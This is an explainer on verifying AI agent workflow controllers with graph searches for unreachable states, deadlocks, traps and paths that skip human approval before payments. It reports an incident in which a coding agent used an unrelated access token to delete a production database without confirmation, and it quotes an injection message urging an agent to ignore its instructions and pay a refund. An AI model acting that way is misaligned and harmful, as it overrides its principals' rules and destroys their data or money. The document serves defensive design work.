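# Checking AI agent workflows for skipped confirmations, unreachable states and deadlocks

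## Agent workflow controllers as state machines

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task using tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email, delete a file or pay out money. Many agents run inside a controller, which is ordinary software that decides which step of the workflow may come next. The controller of a customer-service agent might make it read the complaint, draft a refund, wait for a member of staff to confirm it, and then pay. The language model does the work within each step, but it cannot go straight from reading the complaint to paying the refund, because the controller has no direct move from the first step to the last.

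This kind of controller is a state machine, with a finite list of states and a finite list of permitted moves between them. Another program can therefore search all of it before the agent is deployed. The search can find steps that no run can reach or leave, and paths to an irreversible action that skip the required human approval. This technique is called reachability analysis, and it is much older than language models.

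This kind of checking comes from work on communication protocols, the rules by which two machines exchange messages over a line. W. C. Lynch's 1968 paper *Reliable full-duplex file transmission over half-duplex telephone line* compares a field-proven scheme with a similar one that is only slightly unreliable, to show how difficult the problem is. Ten years later, Colin West and Pitro Zafiropulo of IBM described a program that checked protocols by working through the combinations of states that two communicating machines could reach. They applied it to X.21, an international standard for data networks.

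An agent that acts without confirmation can do serious damage. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The agent did not ask for confirmation, according to the company's founder (Farrant, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, 2026).

### The controller and the model

Only some agents have a controller that fixes the order of their steps. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, which follow a path coded in advance, from agents in a narrower sense, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, makes the same distinction in its documentation. Agents in the narrower sense run in a loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025)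 describes a version in which the program repeatedly calls the model and carries out the tool calls it returns, until the model gives a final answer, an error occurs or the run reaches a maximum number of turns.

One can also draw that loop as a state machine, with one state for the model, one for each tool, and transitions in both directions between the model and every tool. Searching this graph would show that any tool call can follow any other. That result is nearly useless, because a search is informative when the graph rules out some sequences of calls, and this one rules out none.

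In practice, the two designs are nested. A step called Plan can contain a free loop in which the model looks up orders and rereads the refund policy any number of times, while the controller records only that the run is in Plan. This does no harm as long as the loop cannot call the payment tool.

OpenAI's guide warns that declaring every branch, loop and condition of a workflow graph upfront becomes cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic, and OpenAI's own toolkit lets developers write the logic as ordinary code. The guide also lists refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent, because such decisions take judgement. Deciding whether a customer deserves a refund does take judgement, but the order of drafting, approval and payment requires hardly any. Anthropic says that workflows offer predictability for well-defined tasks, and the sequence of steps around a payment is very well defined.

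In LangGraph, a developer builds the controller from nodes, which are functions that do the work, and edges, which determine what runs next. LangChain distinguishes normal edges, which always lead to the same next node, from conditional edges, which call a routing function after a node has run. The routing function reads the current data, which may include something the model has just written, and returns the name of the next node. Two special markers represent the start and end.

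### Why irreversible steps wait for a person

A later step can fix most of an agent's mistakes, such as a bad draft, but it may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong account. Actions that are hard or impossible to undo are sensitive actions. The usual safeguard is a confirmation state, in which the controller waits for a person to approve or reject the agent's proposed action. OpenAI recommends human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling orders, authorizing large refunds and making payments, until confidence in the agent has grown. It suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and its financial impact.

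In LangGraph, a confirmation state can be coded as a node that calls a function named interrupt. According to LangChain's instructions, the framework then saves the run and waits, indefinitely if necessary, until a person resumes it by answering true or false. The framework restarts the paused node from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped, so a payment that comes before the pause in the same node could go out twice. LangChain therefore advises developers to place side effects after the pause and, where possible, in separate nodes. Waiting for approval and paying are then two states with a transition between them, and a graph search also needs this separation to distinguish them.

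A written instruction does not give the same protection, because a model may not follow a rule in its prompt, whereas a controller cannot take a transition that does not exist. The PocketOS agent was working under project rules against destructive commands without permission, and afterwards listed them among the rules it had broken. According to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), which also relies on the founder's account, the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and sent one command to the hosting provider, whose interface carried it out with no confirmation step. (The company later recovered the data.) The incident also shows a limit of controllers, since a confirmation state protects against an action only if the agent has no other way to perform it.

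### The refund controller

A small example is enough to carry the definitions. The refund controller governs an agent that handles refund requests, and it has eight states.

| State | What happens there | Transitions out |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The model reads the customer's request | Plan |
| Plan | The model drafts a refund | AwaitConfirm |
| AwaitConfirm | The controller waits for a member of staff | Execute (approve), Plan (revise), Cancelled (reject) |
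| Execute | The controller pays the refund | Verify |
| Verify | The agent checks whether the payment went through | Done, Retry |
| Retry | The agent prepares another attempt | AwaitConfirm |
| Done | The run ends after a refund | none |
| Cancelled | The run ends after a rejection | none |

A controller consists of a finite set *S* of states, a set *T* of transitions, an initial state in which every run begins, and a set *F* of final states, or endings. Each transition is an ordered pair (*s*, *t*) that represents a permitted move from *s* to *t*. In the refund controller, *S* has eight members and *T* has nine, the initial state is Intake, and *F* contains Done and Cancelled. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts graphs from LangGraph and three other agent frameworks and checks them. These graphs have the same components, plus labels for the kind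 of each node (tool call, model call, router, human and so on) and each edge, and the names of the tools that each node can call.

A path is a sequence of states in which each state has a transition to the next. The sequence Intake, Plan, AwaitConfirm, Cancelled is a path with three transitions, but Intake, Execute is not a path because *T* does not contain that pair. A state is reachable if some path leads to it from the initial state. The initial state is reachable by a path with no transitions.

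Some transitions have a guard, a condition that must hold before the controller can take them. The three answers at AwaitConfirm guard the three transitions out of it. A developer might also guard Verify→Retry with a limit on the number of attempts, in which case what can happen next depends on both the current step and the number of attempts so far.

A controller's control state is the step it is at. Its full state is the control state together with the value of every variable that affects what can happen next. For example, a run waiting at AwaitConfirm with no failed payments has the same control state as a run waiting there after two, but a different full state. The customer's name is not part of the full state if no guard ever depends on it. Each additional variable multiplies the number of full states, so the full graph can be vastly larger than the graph of control states drawn on a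 whiteboard.

LangChain's documentation uses "state" for the shared data alone, which can cause confusion. A LangGraph node corresponds roughly to a control state, and LangGraph's state supplies the variables. The correspondence is only rough because LangGraph can run several nodes in parallel, and the control state is then the set of all active nodes. The refund controller, however, takes one step at a time.

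### Safety and liveness

Desirable properties of a controller fall into two groups. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a run paying a refund that nobody approved. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every run reaching Done or Cancelled.

A finite path is enough to refute a safety property, because once money has gone out without approval, nothing later in the run can undo the breach. An unfinished run can't refute a liveness property, because a run that hasn't ended after a thousand steps might end at the next one. The counterexample must be a run that gets stuck or goes on forever. An infinite run in a finite graph must keep returning to some state, so a checker can still print the counterexample on one line, as a path into a loop followed by the loop.

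The refund controller fails the liveness property just given. A staff member can keep asking for revisions, which sends the run back and forth between AwaitConfirm and Plan forever, or can never answer. To guarantee the property, a designer has to assume that the person eventually approves or rejects and that payments do not fail forever, or build in limits. The refund controller does satisfy a weaker property, that every reachable state has some path to an ending, as a backward search will show. Safety properties are easier to check than liveness properties, and the event-ordering rules that Agentproof users can write are all safety properties.

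### Searching forward from the start

Breadth-first search finds every state reachable from a given initial state, nearest first. It keeps a record of the states it has found and a queue of those whose outgoing transitions it has yet to examine. Both start with only the initial state. The search removes the state at the front of the queue and follows each of its transitions one step. If a transition leads to a state not yet on record, the search adds the new state to the record and to the back of the queue, and notes the state being examined as its parent. The search repeats these steps until the queue is empty. The record then contains exactly the reachable states.

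Run by hand on the refund controller, with the transitions out of each state in the order given above, the search goes as follows.

| Order of discovery | State | Parent | Transitions from Intake | Where its own transitions lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | none | 0 | Plan (new) |
| 2 | Plan | Intake | 1 | AwaitConfirm (new) |
| 3 | AwaitConfirm | Plan | 2 | Execute (new), Plan (known), Cancelled (new) |
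| 4 | Execute | AwaitConfirm | 3 | Verify (new) |
| 5 | Cancelled | AwaitConfirm | 3 | nowhere |
| 6 | Verify | Execute | 4 | Done (new), Retry (new) |
| 7 | Done | Verify | 5 | nowhere |
| 8 | Retry | Verify | 5 | AwaitConfirm (known) |

The search reached all eight states, so the refund controller has no unreachable states. Seven of the nine transitions led to new states. The other two, AwaitConfirm→Plan and Retry→AwaitConfirm, led back to states the search had already recorded, so it did not explore them again. Skipping recorded states keeps the search from running forever on a graph with loops.

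Storing each state's parent lets the checker show how a run can reach a state, as well as whether it can. For example, following the parents back from Retry gives Verify, Execute, AwaitConfirm, Plan and Intake, and reversing that order gives a complete route from the start to Retry. Such a route is a witness path, the sequence of states a checker prints to show how a fault comes about. Breadth-first search covers all states at one distance before it moves on to the next, so it finds a shortest route, which is easier for a reader to follow than a longer one. Agentproof also prints a path through the graph when one of its checks fails.

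The search's running time grows linearly with the number of states plus the number of transitions. Each state enters the queue at most once, because the search records which states it has already queued. Each transition is examined at most once, when the state it starts from leaves the queue. The refund controller has eight states and nine transitions, so the search takes seventeen small operations. Xavier and colleagues report that their checks finish in under a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

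The search can cover every possible run of the refund controller with little work, even though runs can go through Retry any number of times and so follow infinitely many paths. It doesn't have to list the paths, because what can follow a state in the graph depends only on that state and not on how the run got there. It therefore needs to explore AwaitConfirm only once. A test checks only one run. Xavier and colleagues point out that safeguards that act while the agent is running also catch a fault only when a run takes the offending path.

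### Searching backward from the endings

Forward search finds the states a run can reach, but does not show whether the run can still finish from each of them. A backward search finds every state from which some path leads to an ending, and it needs only a single pass. It starts with all the endings in the queue and follows each transition from its target to its source. Running a separate forward search from each state would give the same answer, but would take as many searches as there are states.

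On the refund controller, the queue starts with Done and Cancelled. The only transition into Done comes from Verify, and the only one into Cancelled comes from AwaitConfirm, so Verify and AwaitConfirm are each one step from an ending. Working backwards, the search finds Execute from Verify, Plan and Retry from AwaitConfirm, and Intake from Plan. The remaining transitions lead to states it has already found. The search again records all eight states after nine transitions. Each state's pointer now gives the next step towards the nearest ending, so the route from Intake goes through Plan and AwaitConfirm to Cancelled.

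The two results are most useful when compared. Let *R* be the set of states that the forward search finds and *B* the set that the backward search finds. No run can enter a state outside *R*. A state in *R* but outside *B* is worse, because a run can enter it and then never finish. Agentproof checks for this by requiring *R* to be a subset of *B*. In the refund controller, both sets contain all eight states, so the graph has a path to an end from every state a run can reach.

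### Branches as free choices

Both searches treat every transition in the graph as one that some run takes, without predicting what will be chosen at a branch. A person makes that choice at AwaitConfirm. At Verify, the model may well make it, if the developer lets it read the bank's reply and judge whether the payment succeeded.

This pessimism is reasonable for a language model, because its output depends on text that strangers can write. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. Xavier and colleagues treat model outputs as untrusted and check only properties that do not depend on what the model writes. If no sequence of choices leads to a forbidden state, neither a careless model nor a manipulated one can reach it. This result still holds if the model is replaced, as long as the controller stays the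 same.

Under this assumption, the absence of a path proves more than the presence of one. If the graph contains every transition the running program can make (whether it does is a separate problem), then every real run is a path in the graph once the values of its variables are left out. Guards can only remove runs, so if the graph has no path to a state, no run can reach it. For example, a search that starts from Cancelled finds only Cancelled, so once a member of staff has rejected a refund, that run cannot pay it, whatever the model writes and whatever the variables contain.

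A path in the graph does not prove that a run can follow it. In the refund controller, Execute lies on a loop, so some paths pass through it five times, and a check for a fifth payment attempt will raise an alarm. But if the controller counts retries and a guard allows Verify→Retry only while the count is below three, a run can make at most four attempts, the first and three retries, and the alarm is false. The developer can read the witness path to find the guard that blocks it, or make the count part of the state and search again. The new search covers at most 32 combinations, because there are eight control states and four possible counts for each.

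The backward search can miss deadlocks because it ignores guards. If it doesn't find a state, no run can finish from that state. But if it does find one, guards may still block the path to the end. For example, with the limit of three retries and a guard that requires a successful payment for Verify→Done, a run whose fourth attempt fails is stuck at Verify because it can neither retry nor move to Done. The graph still shows two transitions out of Verify, and the backward search lists Verify as one step from Done.

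## Unreachable states, dead ends, deadlocks and endless loops

The run stuck at Verify is deadlocked, which only a search of full states can detect. Other faults are visible in the control graph itself, and small changes to the refund controller can cause them.

### Unreachable states

An unreachable state is one that the forward search never visits. Suppose a developer redirects two transitions so that Plan and Retry both lead straight to Execute. The search then finds Intake, Plan, Execute, Verify, Done and Retry. It does not find AwaitConfirm, because no transition leads there any more, or Cancelled, which can only be reached from AwaitConfirm. The list of states still includes an approval step, but the agent now pays every refund without asking anyone.

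If the developer redirects only Plan, the search still reaches AwaitConfirm through Execute, Verify and Retry, so it reports nothing, even though the first payment goes out unapproved. A reachable confirmation state therefore does not prove that every payment passes through it.

Many unreachable states are harmless leftovers. A team might replace a state called ManualReview with AwaitConfirm and delete the transitions into the old state but not the state itself. This doesn't change how any run behaves, but deleting the old state is still worthwhile because someone could reconnect it by mistake. An unreachable state is a warning sign when it is meant to protect something, as a confirmation state, an error handler or a loop limit does, because it means a safeguard the designer intended does not work. For example, if the transition AwaitConfirm→Cancelled is removed, every run can still finish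 at Done, but staff can no longer reject a refund.

An unreachable loop limit can be hard to spot because it often depends on a variable. Suppose the developer adds an Escalate state that hands the request to a person after three failed payments. Retry adds one to a count, and a guard allows the transition Verify→Escalate when the count is three. But AwaitConfirm, which every retry passes through, resets the count to zero. The count never gets past one, so Escalate never runs and the retries can go on forever. A search that includes the count will show that Escalate is unreachable, but a search of control states alone will miss this because it ignores the guard.

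*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes APSIS, a program that extracts workflow graphs from several agent frameworks and checks them for known error patterns. It found bugs in open-source projects, including a failure counter that kept resetting, so that runs never reached the cap on failures, and a loop whose step-count guard was unreachable. The projects' maintainers fixed both.

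### Dead ends and traps

A dead end is a control state that is not an ending and has no outgoing transition. For example, deleting Retry→AwaitConfirm makes Retry a dead end. A program can find dead ends without a search by listing every state that has no outgoing transition and is not in *F*. The forward search then supplies the witness path, here Intake→Plan→AwaitConfirm→Execute→Verify→Retry, which every run whose payment fails will follow.

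The framework determines what happens next. A LangGraph run ends when every node is inactive and no messages are in transit, according to LangChain's *Graph API*. A LangGraph version of the damaged controller would therefore stop at Retry and appear to have finished normally, even though the customer had no refund and nobody was working on the case.

A trap is a set of states where a run can keep moving forever but can never reach an ending. Suppose some payments take a day to settle, so the developer adds a state called Pending, in which the controller waits an hour, and a state called Poll, in which it asks the bank again. Verify leads to Pending, Pending leads to Poll, and Poll leads back to Pending, but the developer forgets to add a transition from Poll to Done. The forward search now finds ten states, while the backward search still finds eight because it doesn't reach Pending or Poll.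 A scan for dead ends would not report these two states, because each has a transition out.

The difference between the two searches can also include states that lead only into a trap. If Verify led only to Pending, a run could not finish from Verify or Execute either, and the list would grow to four states. Once a run reaches a state on this list, it can never leave the list, because any state with a transition to a state that can finish can also finish. The point of no return is therefore the last state on the witness path that is not on the list. In this version it is AwaitConfirm, and the staff member who approves the refund unknowingly commits the run to never finishing.

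A checker can separate the trap from the states that lead into it by looking for strongly connected components, the largest sets of states in which every state can reach every other. Pending and Poll form such a set. Execute and Verify are outside it because a run passes through each once and cannot return. APSIS uses the same idea and reports a loop when it finds no suitable exit.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the fault with a research workflow in LangGraph. One agent gathers material, a second analyses it and a third verifies the analysis, but the third always hands control back to the second. LangGraph compiles this without an error. They connect the example to an incident in which one run cost $47,000, when a properly limited run should have cost less than $50.

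LangGraph limits the length of a run by counting super-steps, which are rounds in which all the active nodes run at once. Since version 1.1.4, the default limit has been 10,007 super-steps, and LangGraph raises an error when a run exceeds it. The research workflow runs one agent per super-step, so the limit would stop the loop after about ten thousand agent calls, and the run would end without a result.

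### Loops that can end but need not

The revision loop between Plan and AwaitConfirm can go on forever, but it is not a trap, because the staff member can still approve or reject after any number of revision requests. The backward search finds both Plan and AwaitConfirm.

Proving that runs end despite such a loop requires a fairness assumption, which excludes runs in which a transition is available again and again but never taken. For a single controller, it is enough to assume that a run which visits a state infinitely often takes each of that state's transitions infinitely often. Suppose that every reachable state has a path to an ending, but some run goes on forever. Because the graph is finite, the run must visit some state infinitely often. By the fairness assumption, it also takes the first transition on that state's path to an ending infinitely often, and so visits the next state on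 the path infinitely often. The same argument applies to each later state on the path, so the run reaches the ending and stops, which contradicts the supposition.

*The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management* (van der Aalst, 1998) defends an assumption of this kind for office workflows. It argues that people, applications and outside parties make the choices and should not create an infinite loop. Such a loop is also easy to notice by counting how often each task has run for the same case.

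Van der Aalst also showed that this fairness assumption can be too weak when branches run in parallel. In his example, two branches each produce a result that later expires, and the final task needs both results at once. The branches can take turns, so that one result always expires before the other is ready. Every task that keeps becoming available does run, but the final task never becomes available. He therefore assumes a stronger form of fairness, which corresponds to picking at random among the available tasks.

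Fairness is a riskier assumption for agents, because a language model that reads much the same text on every round may well make the same choice each time. Chen and colleagues point out that the designer of a business process writes the condition for leaving a loop, whereas an agent's loop may end only when the model produces a certain value. They found such a loop in CopilotKit, an open-source project, and its maintainers confirmed the problem. An explicit limit on the number of rounds prevents this. If the refund controller counts revisions and allows only approval or rejection after the fifth, the revision loop disappears from the graph of full states, because each round raises the count and nothing lowers it.

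### Deadlock between two controllers

A deadlock can also arise between two controllers that each work correctly on their own. Suppose controllers A and B both need to change a customer record and the company's ledger. Each must first lock both, which keeps other programs out until it releases the locks. A locks the record and then the ledger, while B locks them in the opposite order. Each controller goes through four states, which are idle, holds first, holds both and done, and it releases its locks on reaching done.

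Each graph alone is a straight line of four states. Every state is reachable and leads to done, so none of the checks described so far would report anything. To find the fault, a program has to search the pairs of states that the two controllers can be in at the same time. The search starts with both idle, and each transition moves one controller one step if the lock it needs is free.

| | B idle | B holds ledger | B holds both | B done |
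|---|---|---|---|---|
| A idle | reachable | reachable | reachable | reachable |
| A holds record | reachable | reachable, deadlock | unreachable | reachable |
| A holds both | reachable | unreachable | unreachable | reachable |
| A done | reachable | reachable | reachable | reachable |

Of the 16 pairs, 13 are reachable. In the other three, both controllers would hold the same lock, which locks are meant to prevent, so these pairs should be unreachable.

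The deadlock is two transitions from the start. Controller A locks the record and controller B locks the ledger, then A waits for the ledger and B waits for the record. A backward search from the pair of states in which both controllers are done finds the other twelve reachable pairs but not the deadlocked one. Ordinary testing could easily miss the deadlock, because nothing goes wrong if either controller takes both its locks before the other takes any.

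The usual fix is to make all controllers take locks in the same order. If B also locks the record first, only 12 pairs are reachable, and the only one without a further move is the pair in which both controllers are done. A common order prevents deadlock for any number of controllers and locks. The controller holding the lock furthest along in the order can only be waiting for a later lock, which nobody holds, so at least one controller can always move. However, every controller has to follow the order, including those that other teams write later.

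### When waiting is a fault

A controller at AwaitConfirm isn't deadlocked just because nobody has answered yet. Van der Aalst distinguishes a task that is ready to run from one that is running. A workflow system can offer work to an employee, but it can't force the employee to do it or a customer to return a form. When he checks a workflow, he assumes that people, messages and clocks will supply whatever each task is waiting for.

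A workflow waiting for a person's answer is deadlocked if the answer can never come. Van der Aalst describes a complaints process in which the person who evaluates a complaint may not also check how colleagues handled it. Three employees are qualified to do the check, so two are always left. If the company had only one such employee, every complaint that needed a check would wait forever. A search can find this deadlock only if the workflow model includes who may answer, instead of treating the person as always able to answer.

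APSIS goes further and counts a step at which a person must act as an ending, because a run may pause there. This avoids false alarms about ordinary approvals, but it can hide real faults. Suppose a developer deletes the approve and reject transitions from AwaitConfirm and leaves only the one for revisions. No run can then finish, and a backward search from Done and Cancelled finds none of the states a run can reach. If AwaitConfirm also counts as an ending, the search starts there too and finds Intake and Plan, so every reachable state passes this check. It is safer to treat a human pause as an ordinary state and require a path from it to a real ending.

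Two approval queues can also wait on each other. Suppose a large refund needs approval from both the finance and fraud teams, and each team's queue holds the request back until the other team has approved it. Each queue is either waiting or approved, which gives four combined states, but the search can't get from the first, in which both are waiting, to any of the other three. To either team, the request looks like any other that is waiting for a colleague. The teams can fix this by agreeing who goes first or by deciding independently.

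A timeout is a clock-triggered transition out of a waiting state. If AwaitConfirm moves to Cancelled after three days, the controller no longer depends on the person answering. Moving to Execute instead would treat silence as approval. The controller must also wait until either the answer arrives or the timeout expires before choosing a transition. In the complaints process, the company sends the customer a questionnaire and continues without it if the customer doesn't return it in time. Van der Aalst points out that if the system chose the outcome when it sent the questionnaire, it could reject forms that arrived in time or wait forever for forms that never came.

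Timeouts can also break the deadlock between A and B. If a controller releases its first lock and returns to idle after waiting too long for its second, every reachable pair of states has a path to the end. But both controllers might time out, start again and block each other again, any number of times. The deadlock has become a loop that might never end, so programmers often make each controller wait for a random time before retrying.

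### Parallel branches and soundness

Workflows that split into branches and join again can fail in ways that the refund controller can't. Suppose Plan sends each request to either a fraud check or a balance check, and a step called Combine waits for both results before going on to AwaitConfirm. Every run gets stuck at Combine, because only one of the checks ever starts. The forward and backward searches miss this fault because they treat two arrows into a state as alternatives, so they find a path through either check to Combine and onwards. To find the fault, a search has to record the set of steps that are active or finished, and apply the joining rule at Combine. APSIS has a rule for joins like this one, whose predecessors can never all arrive.

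The opposite mistake is to start both checks and let the next step run whenever either one finishes. That step then runs twice, and if it is the payment step, the customer gets two refunds. Chen and colleagues found a joining step that fired twice in a project called SurfSense. To avoid both mistakes, van der Aalst's rule is that branches that start together should meet at a join that waits for all of them, and alternative branches at one that does not wait.

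His general standard for a correct workflow, soundness, applies to workflow nets, a kind of Petri net. In a Petri net, tokens mark how far the work has got, and there can be several at once, so the net can represent parallel branches. A workflow net has one place where a token starts and one where it should end up. The net is sound if it meets three conditions.

- A run can always complete. From every state that a run can reach, some sequence of tasks leads to the end. Dead ends, traps and deadlocks all break this condition.
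- A run completes properly. When a token arrives at the end, no other tokens are left anywhere. A branch that is still working after the run has supposedly finished breaks this condition, and so does a final step that runs twice. The refund controller can't break it, because it is only ever in one state.
- No task is dead. Every task can run in at least one case. In the refund controller, where the work happens inside the states, a dead task is an unreachable state.

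A sound workflow can contain a loop that may end but could also repeat forever, so van der Aalst needs the fairness assumption to conclude that every case will finish.

He proved that a net is sound exactly when the same net, with a transition added from its end back to its start, is live and bounded. Live means that every task can always become possible again, and bounded means that tokens cannot pile up without limit. Testing this can require an enormous amount of computation for nets in general, but it takes only polynomial time for a large class that covers most of the workflow products he examined.

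Van der Aalst leaves data out of these checks and assumes that a run can take any branch at each choice. He argues that a workflow that is sound without its data is also sound with it. This is true only if the data leave every branch possible. The refund controller, for example, is sound without its data, but its guards can leave a run stuck at Verify.

*Soundness of Workflow Nets*, a survey of eight versions of soundness by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, describes a weaker standard called relaxed soundness, which requires only that every task take part in at least one run that completes properly. This standard allows deadlocks and endless loops as long as the run could have gone another way. That might be acceptable for a sketch of how an office works, but hardly for a controller that pays out money, because an AI model may choose a branch that deadlocks or never ends.

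### Evidence from business processes

Researchers have checked large collections of process diagrams that companies drew long before they had AI agents. In one study cited in the survey, at least 10% of more than 2,000 process models had errors. In a reference collection of 604 models from the software company SAP, a simple method found obvious flaws in at least 5.6%, and a more precise analysis later found flaws in 20.9%. Many of the errors came from joining branches with the wrong kind of join. Others came from confusing two things in a single model. For example, one SAP model confused a vacant position with the applications for it, so it deadlocked when more than one person applied.

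These figures show that people who draw workflows without a checker often make mistakes, even in an established collection. But they are a poor guide to the error rate in agent controllers, because mismatched joins require parallel branches, which a controller that takes one step at a time doesn't have.

The checks are fast on models of this kind. In *Analysis on Demand*, Fahland, Favre and colleagues (2011) used three methods to test 735 industrial models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields for deadlocks and faulty synchronization. They concluded that a few milliseconds per model were enough, which is fast enough for an editor to check a model while someone is drawing it.

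### Checks that libraries already run

Some ordinary programming libraries run these checks automatically, including python-statemachine, a library for writing state machines in Python. According to the *Validations* page of its documentation, it refuses to create a state machine that has an unreachable state or a dead end (a state that has no way out and is not an ending, which the library calls a "trap state"). If the machine has any endings, the library also requires a path to one of them from every other state, which rules out traps. It would therefore reject the refund controller with the bypassed approval step, the one with the dead end at Retry and the one with the loop between Pending and Poll.

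Developers can switch off each of the three checks. The library also skips all three when it loads a state machine from an SCXML, JSON or YAML file, on the grounds that such files can legitimately contain structures the checks would reject. The checks also don't determine whether a guard can ever be true. The library only checks that a guard is a valid expression and that the names in it exist, so it would accept the controller with the unreachable Escalate.

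Sources conflict on whether LangGraph detects disconnected nodes. LangChain gives orphaned nodes as an example of what LangGraph checks for when it compiles a graph. But Chen and colleagues show a graph with a node that is never connected to anything, and report that the Python version compiles it without flagging the node. They cite a GitHub request for a check that would catch such nodes. Gupta (2026) proposed one in February, in *fix(langgraph): add compile-time detection of detached nodes*, covering nodes that no run can reach. The proposal suggests that LangGraph did not already catch them.

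The check is harder to write for LangGraph than for python-statemachine, because a LangGraph node can set the next node at run time by returning a Command object. A node with no edge leading to it may therefore still be reachable. To handle this, LangGraph's JavaScript version requires developers to declare the possible destinations of any node that routes this way. LangChain's JavaScript reference page *Graph* lists orphaned nodes among the faults that validation looks for. According to LangChain, the error message for an orphaned node means that LangGraph could not identify an edge into it.

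Checking that every state has an incoming edge can miss unreachable states that a search from the start state would find. The python-statemachine documentation includes a traffic light with a hazard state whose only transition leads back to itself. That transition counts as an incoming edge, so the state would pass the check, but no run can reach it.

All 135 faulty workflows in Chen and colleagues' benchmark passed their frameworks' built-in validators. The validators may still catch other faults, because the benchmark consists of bugs that users reported, and users are less likely to report a fault that stops a workflow from compiling.

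## Paths that reach an action without confirmation

Suppose the refund controller goes straight from Plan to Execute, but still goes from Retry to AwaitConfirm. The first payment then goes out unapproved, and none of the checks described so far would reject the controller. To catch this, a checker needs a rule that every path to Execute must pass through AwaitConfirm first.

The usual policy requires an approval before each sensitive action on every path. Let *E* be the set of states that carry out a sensitive action, and *P* the set of transitions by which a person approves one. In the refund controller, *E* contains only Execute, and *P* contains only the approve transition from AwaitConfirm to Execute. Formally, the policy requires every path from the initial state to a state in *E* to include a transition in *P*. A path that breaks the policy is called a shortcut.

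### The removal test

The simplest check deletes every confirmation state, along with its transitions, and runs the forward search again. If the search still reaches a sensitive action, it has found a path that skips confirmation. When AwaitConfirm is deleted from the original refund controller, the search reaches only Intake and Plan, so the controller passes. In the version where Plan leads directly to Execute, the search reaches Execute and prints Intake→Plan→Execute.

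Deleting the confirmation states leaves exactly the paths that avoid all of them, so the test finds every such path with at most one extra search.

Xavier and colleagues include the removal test in Agentproof as an option, for which the developer lists the sensitive tools. Their basic human-approval check only tests whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. The faulty controller contains one, so it would pass the basic check but fail the removal test.

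The list of sensitive states, *E*, must be complete. If the model can call the payment tool from its free loop inside Plan, then Plan also belongs in *E*, and the test fails.

### Dominators

Compilers do the same kind of check on programs, which they can represent as graphs of blocks of code. A compiler often has to determine whether one block must have run before another, for example before it reuses a value that the earlier block computed. This relation is called dominance. In a workflow, a state *d* dominates a state *n* if every path from the start to *n* passes through *d*. The removal test for a single confirmation state therefore checks whether AwaitConfirm dominates Execute.

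Reese Prosser introduced dominators in 1959, and compiler writers now have fast algorithms for finding them. *Finding Dominators via Disjoint Set Union* (2013) describes methods that find every state's dominators in linear or nearly linear time. Each state except the start has an immediate dominator, the nearest of the other states that dominate it. Linking every state to its immediate dominator produces a tree. In the refund controller, the tree runs from Intake through Plan to AwaitConfirm, which has Cancelled and Execute below it. Verify is below Execute, and Done and Retry are below Verify. Every payment must pass through the states above Execute.

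One such tree covers every sensitive action in a controller, which is convenient when there are dozens. It can also make a fault easier to understand. In the version where Plan leads to Execute, AwaitConfirm is below Retry in the tree, and Retry is below Execute. Execute therefore dominates AwaitConfirm, so the controller can't ask for approval until it has already made a payment.

When a controller has several confirmation states, the removal test deletes them all together. Suppose small refunds go to a team leader and large ones to a manager, and both approvals lead to Execute. Every refund passes through one of the two confirmation states, but neither state dominates Execute, because a run can go through the other one.

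Checking whether every path to an action passes through a confirmation is easy because the developer already knows which states ask for confirmation. Finding unknown sets of states that jointly dominate another is harder. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Finding All Double-Vertex Dominators of a Given Vertex* (2015) deals with pairs and describes an earlier method for sets of up to *k* states, whose running time grows as *n* to the power *k* in a graph of *n* states.

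### Deleting the approval, not the state

A run can pass through AwaitConfirm without receiving approval. Suppose the answer "revise" leads to a new state, Redraft, where the model applies the staff member's correction, and Redraft leads straight to Execute. Nobody has approved the corrected refund, but the run has been through AwaitConfirm, so the controller passes the removal test. The controller would also pass if a developer connected the reject answer to Execute by mistake.

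The fix is to keep AwaitConfirm in the graph and delete only the transitions in *P*. In the original controller, the search reaches Intake, Plan, AwaitConfirm and Cancelled, but not Execute. In the version with Redraft, it does reach Execute, with the witness path Intake→Plan→AwaitConfirm→Redraft→Execute. This test also finds every shortcut that the cruder test finds, because a path that avoids AwaitConfirm can't use its approve transition.

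For this to work, each transition needs a label for the answer or event that triggers it. Suppose approval and a timeout both lead from AwaitConfirm to Execute. If the graph records only pairs of states, the two transitions look like one, and deleting it hides the fact that silence also leads to a payment. With labels, the checker can delete the approval and keep the timeout. (When no reviewer responds, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a safe fallback that typically blocks the operation.)

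Agentproof marks which edges are conditional but not which answer each one depends on, and its removal test deletes whole human steps. It would therefore accept a controller that pays after a rejection.

### One approval, two payments

Suppose staff get tired of approving the same refund each time a payment fails, so a developer adds a transition from Retry to Execute. The search still finds the same four states when the approve transition is deleted, because a run can reach Retry only after making an approved payment. The controller passes the check, but it can now pay twice on one approval. If the bank is slow to confirm the first payment and Verify wrongly reports a failure, the customer gets two refunds.

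The policy as stated allows one approval to cover several payments, because it requires only that an approval come somewhere earlier on the path. A stricter policy requires an approval before the first payment and a new one between each payment and the next. Deleting parts of the graph can't test this stricter policy, because the same control state may be acceptable on one path and not on another. The search has to track whether the run has an unused approval.

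A monitor can detect when a run reaches an action without confirmation. It is a small automaton that tracks the steps of a run and records whether the run has broken a rule. This one has three states: unapproved, approved and violated. It starts in unapproved and changes state according to three transition rules.

- When the run leaves Execute, the monitor returns to unapproved.
- When the run takes an approve transition, the monitor moves to approved.
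- When the run enters Execute while the monitor is in unapproved, the monitor moves to violated and stays there.

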